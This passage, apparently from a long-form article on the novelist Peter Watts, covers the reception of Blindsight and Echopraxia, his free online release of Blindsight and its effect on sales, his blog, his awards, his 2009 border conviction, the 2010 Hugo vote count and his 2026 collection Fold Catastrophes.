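In *Unthought* (2017), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles discusses *Blindsight* and Tom McCarthy's *Remainder* as stories about the drawbacks of consciousness. She defines cognition as interpreting information in a context that gives it meaning, and she argues that brains do a great deal of this without awareness and that some machines do it too. By that definition, a scrambler interprets meaning as much as a person does. Hayles thinks people give consciousness too much importance, but she doesn't call it a parasite. The evidence in Watts's notes fits her position better than Sarasti's.

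In *Discognition* (2016), the critic Steven Shaviro is less troubled by the idea that consciousness might be useless. He treats sentience as a matter of feeling before knowing, and he values aesthetic experience because it serves no purpose beyond itself. Watts partly agrees, suggesting in his notes that art may be an exception to his argument because it seems to need some self-awareness. But as an example of where such pleasures lead, he cites laboratory rats that stimulated their own brains until they starved.

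Bear (2011), in *Best SFF Novels of the Decade*, called *Blindsight* the best hard science fiction novel of its decade, though she was not convinced of everything its argument implied. She could think of only one other novel that treated consciousness as self-destructive, Kurt Vonnegut's *Galapagos*. The reviewer in Reactor's *The Consciousness Glitch* (2010) insisted that the novel was also hilarious.

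The usual complaint about *Blindsight* is that it is too dense. John Clute wrote in his review that its "sclerosis" came close to shutting Watts off from most of his potential readers. Watts (2006), in *No Moods, Ads, or Cutesy Fucking Icons*, replied that the book was perhaps his most technical but had won far more praise than the Rifters novels. Readers had told him they loved it without following all the terms, as people enjoy sea stories without knowing the knots. But he had also worried about the density. He wrote in the acknowledgments that theory had threatened to overwhelm the story, and he had cut a speech about how scramblers evolve because there was already too much theorising. Classics of Science Fiction's *BLINDSIGHT by Peter Watts* (2026) describes the result as mostly a series of lectures. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry on Watts, which Clute co-signed, says "His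 voice is needed in these years," so Clute's reservations either didn't last or didn't matter much.

### Echopraxia

*Echopraxia* (2014) is set some years after *Theseus* left, while Keeton is still on his way home. Daniel Brüks, a field biologist with none of the usual enhancements, is working in the Oregon desert when an escaped vampire, Valerie, attacks a nearby monastery. He ends up on a ship bound for the Icarus array, the station near the sun that supplied *Theseus* with fuel. Keeton's father, Jim Moore, is on board, listening obsessively to transmissions from his son. At Icarus they find a thin, slime-like intelligence that has come back along the fuel beam, and they call it Portia. By the end Brüks has brought it to Earth inside his body.

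The monastery belongs to the Bicameral order, whose members have rewired their brains so that they think together as a single mind. Their speech sounds like gibberish and they reach their results in something like religious ecstasy, but the results are correct. They believe that the universe runs like a computation, and that God is a kind of virus in it that can be seen where physical law breaks down. Brüks thinks scientists deserve trust because they can show how they got their answers. Lianna Lutterodt, who interprets for the order, presses him on how much he also takes on trust. He has no good reply, because the monks' methods work better than his and he couldn't follow the explanation if they gave him one.

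The title of *Echopraxia* refers to a disorder in which people involuntarily copy the movements of others, and it fits Brüks. He believes he is making choices, but the monks and Valerie have been steering him from the start. After depicting intelligence without a self in *Blindsight*, Watts gives Brüks a self that has almost no influence over events.

Seliger, in *My Amazon review of Peter Watts's Blindsight*, took from *Echopraxia* the idea that technology can turn myth or nightmare into fact. Dunn (2018), in *Blindsight & Echopraxia by Peter Watts*, found both novels impressive. They have also appeared in one volume as *Firefall*. *Echopraxia* is harder to follow than *Blindsight*, because Keeton's job in *Blindsight* is to explain cleverer people to everyone else, while Brüks and the reader are mostly at a loss in *Echopraxia*. This confusion suits a book about being outclassed, but it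 makes some plot turns seem arbitrary.

Watts has added shorter pieces to the series. "The Colonel" (2014) follows Moore as he deals with the threat from human group minds. "ZeroS" (2017) is about soldiers whose commanders switch off their consciousness in combat, so that they watch their own bodies fight. "The Twenty-One Second God" (2025) returns to the subject of merged minds.

### From scramblers to chatbots

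The reviewer at Classics of Science Fiction finds the premise of *Blindsight* much easier to accept in 2026 than in 2006, now that billions of people talk to intelligent chatbots that presumably aren't conscious. The comparison is fair, since *Rorschach* also learned to talk from human messages. But chatbots learned from the writing of conscious people, so they don't show that evolution could produce intelligence without consciousness. There is also no agreed test for whether chatbots are conscious.

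Watts has moved somewhat away from Sarasti's position. A few years after *Blindsight*, he wrote on his blog about the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella's proposal that consciousness evolved to settle conflicts between commands to the muscles, as when someone carrying a very hot dish wants both to drop it and to get it to the table. This would give consciousness a modest function.

In *Conscious AI Is the Second-Scariest Kind*, a March 2024 essay for *The Atlantic*, Watts observed that everyone knows AIs are dangerous, while fewer people admit that they are intelligent and fewer still that they might be conscious. He drew on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that a brain works to reduce the gap between its predictions and its sensory input. On this view, consciousness is needed when predictions fail and fades as a task becomes routine. This is much closer to Sarasti's concession that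 consciousness serves as training wheels than to his description of it as a parasite.

The scramblers in *Blindsight* are frightening because they have no inner life. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Dangers Arise as AI Becomes Humanlike* also separates intelligence from consciousness, but worries that conscious machines would have interests of their own. A machine that disliked surprise would have at least one such interest, which could bring it into conflict with people because they often do surprising things.

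In *Underdog Overdrive*, a blog post from the same month, Watts wrote that people keep asking him to talk about subjects in which he has no expertise. He added that the field was moving so fast that his essay was probably already out of date.

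## Free releases, the blog and the awards

In December 2006, two months after *Blindsight* came out, Watts put the whole novel on his website for free. He later gave this decision most of the credit for the book's survival. In 2009 he wrote on his blog that it had saved his career outright, and in 2014 he told readers on Reddit that sales had tripled within a week. He posted dated notes about the book's sales throughout autumn 2006, so readers can check at least part of the claim.

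### What the licence allows

He had already tried this with older books. On 24 July 2005 Boing Boing (2005), a group blog, announced that *Starfish* and *Maelstrom* were online under a Creative Commons licence, a standard public copyright licence. It let readers share as many copies as they liked and make translations, audiobooks, films or music from the books without asking him, provided the use was non-commercial. In a passage quoted on MetaFilter's *Geothermals make me sleepy* (2005), he suggested writing new stories about his characters or creating "deep-sea-sexual-abuse-role-playing games". He kept the copyright, and the licence didn't affect Tor's right to sell printed copies.

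The best-known advocate of free releases was Cory Doctorow, another Canadian novelist published by Tor and an editor of Boing Boing. Doctorow (2005) said that free copies gained him more sales than they lost, and that his income from writing had doubled every year for about five years. He admitted that he couldn't test this scientifically, since he couldn't go back and publish the same books without the licence. Tor didn't mind, and a MetaFilter commenter signing as "pnh", the initials of the Tor editor Patrick Nielsen Hayden, agreed with Doctorow that most authors have more to fear from obscurity than from piracy.

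### How *Blindsight* sold

Tor published *Blindsight* in early October 2006, and readers soon complained that they couldn't find it. On 2 November Watts passed on his editor David Hartwell's explanation that one of the two big American bookshop chains, Barnes & Noble or Borders, had ordered no copies. A week later he reported that Tor had printed 3,700 copies and shipped about 3,000. Other outlets repeated this, but they relied on Watts. Adweek took it from his blog, and *The brave new world of free fiction* (2007), a feature in the Vancouver newspaper The Province, drew on an interview with him.

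For such a small printing, the book was selling reasonably well. Shops had sold 56 per cent of the shipped copies, or about 1,700, by the end of October. Watts understood that publishers hope to sell half within six weeks and don't often manage it. He couldn't tell whether to be pleased, because Tor might have been counting from September, when early copies could have reached the shops. His later entries give this sequence:

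- **28 November:** A second printing is official, because buyers have spoken for the whole first printing.
- **11 December:** Tor has run out of copies but now wants orders to build up before it reprints. Watts posts the novel free.
- **13 December:** The book's sales ranking on Amazon has fallen "off a cliff".
- **16 December:** The ranking has recovered to about where it was when the book was new.
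- **21 December:** Tor confirms a second printing of 1,000 copies.

Watts told The Province that he had expected the book to fail either way, and preferred a failure that everyone could read for free. He hated the official cover, so he also posted seven alternative dust jackets made from artwork that Tor had turned down.

The timing is the best evidence that the release worked. The ranking had been sinking for weeks, and Watts thought it unlikely that it had revived just then by coincidence. He later simplified the story slightly, writing on 21 December that the revival came within 48 hours, although two days after the release he had reported a collapse. In a comment under *Done Deals & Fair Warnings* on his blog, Watts (2007) added that his numbers had risen sharply in the week after the release and stayed high for as long as he had data.

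In the same comment, Watts reported remarks by two Tor editors. Hartwell had told him that he wished all the firm's books sold that well, and Boing Boing had quoted Nielsen Hayden as saying that initial sales were "poor" until the free release. Both were in a position to know the sales figures. But Hartwell's remark doesn't mention the release, and Watts was using both remarks to argue that the cover had hurt early sales.

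Doctorow described the early sales quite differently when he announced the release in Boing Boing's *Peter Watt's Blindsight*, writing that the book was selling so fast that readers were struggling to find copies. He was a friend of Watts and was promoting the book, and in the statement he quoted, Watts blamed shops for not stocking it. Still, demand clearly exceeded supply before 11 December. *Blindsight* was the best-selling book of November at Borderlands, a specialist shop in San Francisco, and another specialist, Clarkesworld, had sold out. Watts also said in the statement that he had been told of a second printing, so The Province was wrong to report that there had been no plans for one.

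The reviews had also been excellent. Publishers Weekly had given the book a starred review, and a critic in the British magazine Interzone had called it Watts's finest so far. Good reviews and Christmas shopping might have lifted the ranking without any free release. Restocking is a less likely cause, since Tor had no copies left and hadn't yet agreed to print more. The Hugo nomination can't explain a rise in December because it came the following spring, and it may even have resulted from the release. *Every Day is International Pixel-Stained Technopeasant Wretch Day* (2007), a critic's blog post, suggested that the book's easy availability to voters may have been a major factor in putting it on the shortlist.

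Weekly sales figures would show whether sales had begun to rise before 11 December, whether the gain outlasted Christmas, and how many copies a tripling amounted to. Comparing them with sales of other new science fiction hardcovers in the same weeks would remove the effect of the holidays. The tripling can't have amounted to very many copies, because only about 2,000 of the first printing were unsold by the end of October, the reprint added 1,000, and a Toronto shop was still receiving first-printing copies in January.

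The tracking service BookScan collects weekly sales figures but misses many sales. Nielsen Hayden said in a comment on *What publishing is* (2005) that Doctorow's first novel had sold well over one and a half times as many copies as BookScan had counted. The undercount would matter little when comparing one week with the next if it stayed about the same. But no sales data could separate the effect of the free text from that of the publicity it attracted. Doctorow, the novelist John Scalzi and the editor Kathryn Cramer all recommended the book within days of the release. Watts wrote that nobody would have noticed without them, and he expected giving books away to stop working once everyone did it.

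The release probably caused most of the recovery in mid-December, but the claim that it saved his career needs more support. Tor had promised a second printing before the release, though it then wavered. By 2008, Watts told Locus, translation deals for *Blindsight* had earned him significantly more than the North American edition. The free text may have helped with those deals too, since he had gained readers in Russia, Romania and South America, but he didn't say it had led to any of them. Success with *Blindsight* didn't make his next novel easy to place. In the comments on *Sightings in the Wild*, a blog post from several years later, a reader commiserated with Watts over his trouble selling a book called *State of Grace*. *Echopraxia* didn't appear until 2014.

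The release had a clearer effect on Watts himself. The business side of publishing *Blindsight* had put him off writing, but according to The Province, the response to the free edition revived his interest, and he was by then sketching three books. Readers were voluntarily sending him $5 to $50 each, while he earned only two or three dollars per hardcover sold. If the release saved his career, it may have done so mainly by restoring his motivation.

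### The blog and the essays

The archives of Watts's blog on rifters.com go back to 2004. He calls it the 'Crawl, short for newscrawl, and for its first few years it was a simple news page where readers couldn't link to individual entries. He writes there about new research, politics, publishers and his cats. He also reports on reviews of his books and makes a point of including bad ones. When John Clute complained about the density of *Blindsight*, Watts discussed the review at length and guessed that more people would hear of it from him than from the magazine that printed it.

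The site also holds invented documents that extend the novels, such as classified memos and surveillance footage from undersea stations. Biology blogs picked up one piece, "Vampire Domestication", in 2006. A post on Pharyngula, the best known of them, described its information on evolution as "surprisingly accurate" amid the nonsense.

The Open Laboratory, an annual anthology of science blogging, included Watts's "...Because as We All Know, the Green Party Runs the World" as one of the 50 best posts of 2009. He wrote it after someone stole and published emails in which climate scientists were sometimes rude about their critics. He argued that scientists are often unpleasant to one another, and that science works partly because rivals are so keen to find each other's mistakes. From 2011 to 2019 he also wrote a monthly column for the Polish magazine Nowa Fantastyka.

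In 2019 Tachyon published a selection of blog posts and other pieces as *Peter Watts Is an Angry Sentient Tumor*. The title adapts a compliment from the website io9, which said he lodges in the reader's brain like an angry sentient tumor. The reviewer for Strange Horizons found many of the essays to be endearing rants, and noted that Watts could rage about the climate and then write movingly about a cat.

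The blog helped Watts keep readers during the eight years between *Blindsight* and *Echopraxia*. It was less help in finding new ones in 2006, when he had to rely on people with much larger audiences. Teachers have also brought him readers. In *Sightings in the Wild*, he reported that a university philosophy of mind course had made *Blindsight* required reading.

### The awards

Critics had noticed Watts well before he released any of his work for free; *Starfish* was a New York Times Notable Book in 1999. The table lists the main awards for his fiction, taken from his own curriculum vitae.

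| Work | Won | Nominated, did not win |
|---|---|---|
| "A Niche" | Aurora (Canada), 1992 | |
| *Blindsight* | Seiun (Japan), 2014 | Hugo, Locus, Aurora, Sunburst and John W. Campbell Memorial, 2007 |
| "The Island" | Hugo, 2010 | Locus and Theodore Sturgeon, 2010 |
| "The Things" | Shirley Jackson, 2010 | Hugo, Locus and Theodore Sturgeon, 2011 |
| *Echopraxia* | | Aurora and John W. Campbell Memorial, 2015 |
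| *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* | Nowa Fantastyka (Poland), 2019 | Locus and John W. Campbell Memorial, 2019 |

"The Things" retells John Carpenter's 1982 horror film *The Thing* from the alien's point of view.

*Blindsight* won no English-language awards, but besides the Seiun it won prizes in Poland, Russia, Spain and Finland. According to the biography on Tachyon Publications' page for his latest collection, *Fold Catastrophes*, Watts's translators may be better writers than he is. His curriculum vitae lists fifteen translations of *Blindsight*. The novel's reputation in English has grown since the 2007 awards, and readers in a 2012 Locus poll voted it the fifth-best science fiction novel of the 21st century so far.

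### The arrest at the border

On 8 December 2009 Watts was driving home to Canada over the Blue Water Bridge at Port Huron, Michigan, when American border officers picked his rental car for inspection. According to Locus' *Peter Watts Found Guilty* (2010), he said he had only asked why they were searching the car, and they then beat and maced him. Officers said he had ignored their instructions. Kotaku's *Hugo Nominated Sci Fi Author Convicted in Border Melee* reported that one of them, Andrew Beaudry, claimed Watts had pulled him into the car and tried to choke him. Associated Press (2010) reported that Watts testified he had been trying to comply. An officer admitted in court to punching him.

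A county jury convicted him on 19 March 2010. Michigan law treats assaulting, resisting and obstructing an officer as a single offence, and the local newspaper reported that the jury had found him guilty of all three. Watts objected that he had not been convicted of assault. File 770's *Looking Down the Road* reported that a juror had written to him to say the same, explaining that he had felt bound to convict for resisting and obstruction. If the other jurors agreed, the jury did not accept the story about choking.

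When an officer ordered him to the ground, Watts had asked "What is the problem?" He thought the jury was left to decide whether this was refusal or only slowness to obey. The prosecutor, Mary Kelly, said people have to listen when an officer gives a command, according to a news report quoted in *Canadian author convicted in border incident* (nitroglycol, 2010). Watts disagreed with the verdict but wrote that, as far as he could tell, the trial had been fair. His friend David Nickle was angrier, and wrote in *Peter Watts was convicted today* that the justice system had "failed profoundly", though supporters had raised plenty of money for the defence.

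A report to the court recommended months in jail, but on 26 April the judge gave Watts 60 days, suspended on payment of a $500 fine, $1,000 in costs and some small fees, according to File 770's *Peter Watts Receives Suspended Sentence*. The offence is a felony, and the conviction bars him from entering the United States.

### Did outrage win him the Hugo?

"The Island" won its Hugo that September, and Watts has joked ever since that he owes it to fans' outrage over his arrest. This is possible, because voting stayed open until 31 July, three months after his sentencing (The Hugo Awards, *2010 Hugo Award Winners*, 2010).

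Members of the World Science Fiction Convention rank the finalists. The counters eliminate the story in last place, pass its ballots to the voters' next choices, and repeat until two stories remain. Aussiecon 4's *2010 Hugo Awards Voting and Nominations* (2010) reports that 154 of the 775 ballots ranked Watts first and 179 ranked Charles Stross's "Overtime" first. If a large group of angry fans had voted for Watts as a protest, most would presumably have put him first. He was still 12 votes behind Stross when three stories were left. The counters then eliminated Rachel Swirsky's "Eros, Philia, Agape", which sent 76 ballots to Watts and 61 to Stross, and Watts won by 331 to 328.

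He therefore won because enough people who preferred other stories liked his better than Stross's. That doesn't look like a protest vote, but he would have lost if just two of the voters who ranked him above Stross had ranked him below. In the months after a widely reported trial, sympathy very likely swayed at least two people. It may well have decided the result, but it can't account for most of his support.

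The story also appealed to people who had no reason to protest, and five best-of-the-year anthologies reprinted it. Three of those reprints are weaker evidence of its appeal, because Gardner Dozois and Jonathan Strahan had edited the book in which "The Island" first appeared, and Hartwell was Watts's own editor at Tor. The other two editors, Rich Horton and Allan Kaster, had no such connection.

### *Fold Catastrophes*

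Tachyon published *Fold Catastrophes*, Watts's first collection of stories since 2013, on 22 September 2026. In one story, a contaminated water supply makes people violent when they see the Google logo, and in another, humans try to stop something from colonising the sun. The book also reprints the Sunflower story about passing through a star and the recent one about a short-lived group mind, and includes one previously unpublished piece.

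The novelist Richard K. Morgan wrote the introduction. He recalls that in 2009 a video-game company approached him and Watts for the same job without telling either about the other, and that Watts acted against his own interests by writing to warn him.

The early reception has been warm, although most of what is on record is praise the publisher selected. Tachyon Publications quotes the novelists Alastair Reynolds and Robert Charles Wilson, and a Locus reviewer who admired the alien points of view but found Watts just as perceptive about ordinary anxiety and self-doubt, an unusual compliment for a writer critics mostly praise for his ideas. On his blog, Watts called some of the endorsements "suspiciously effusive" and credited Tachyon's publicist, who had booked him on four podcasts in a month. He thought Tor would have placed a few advertisements and left the book to succeed or fail on its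 own. In November 2006 Watts had emailed Tor's publicity department to ask whether anyone was assigned to *Blindsight*, and a week later he had no reply.
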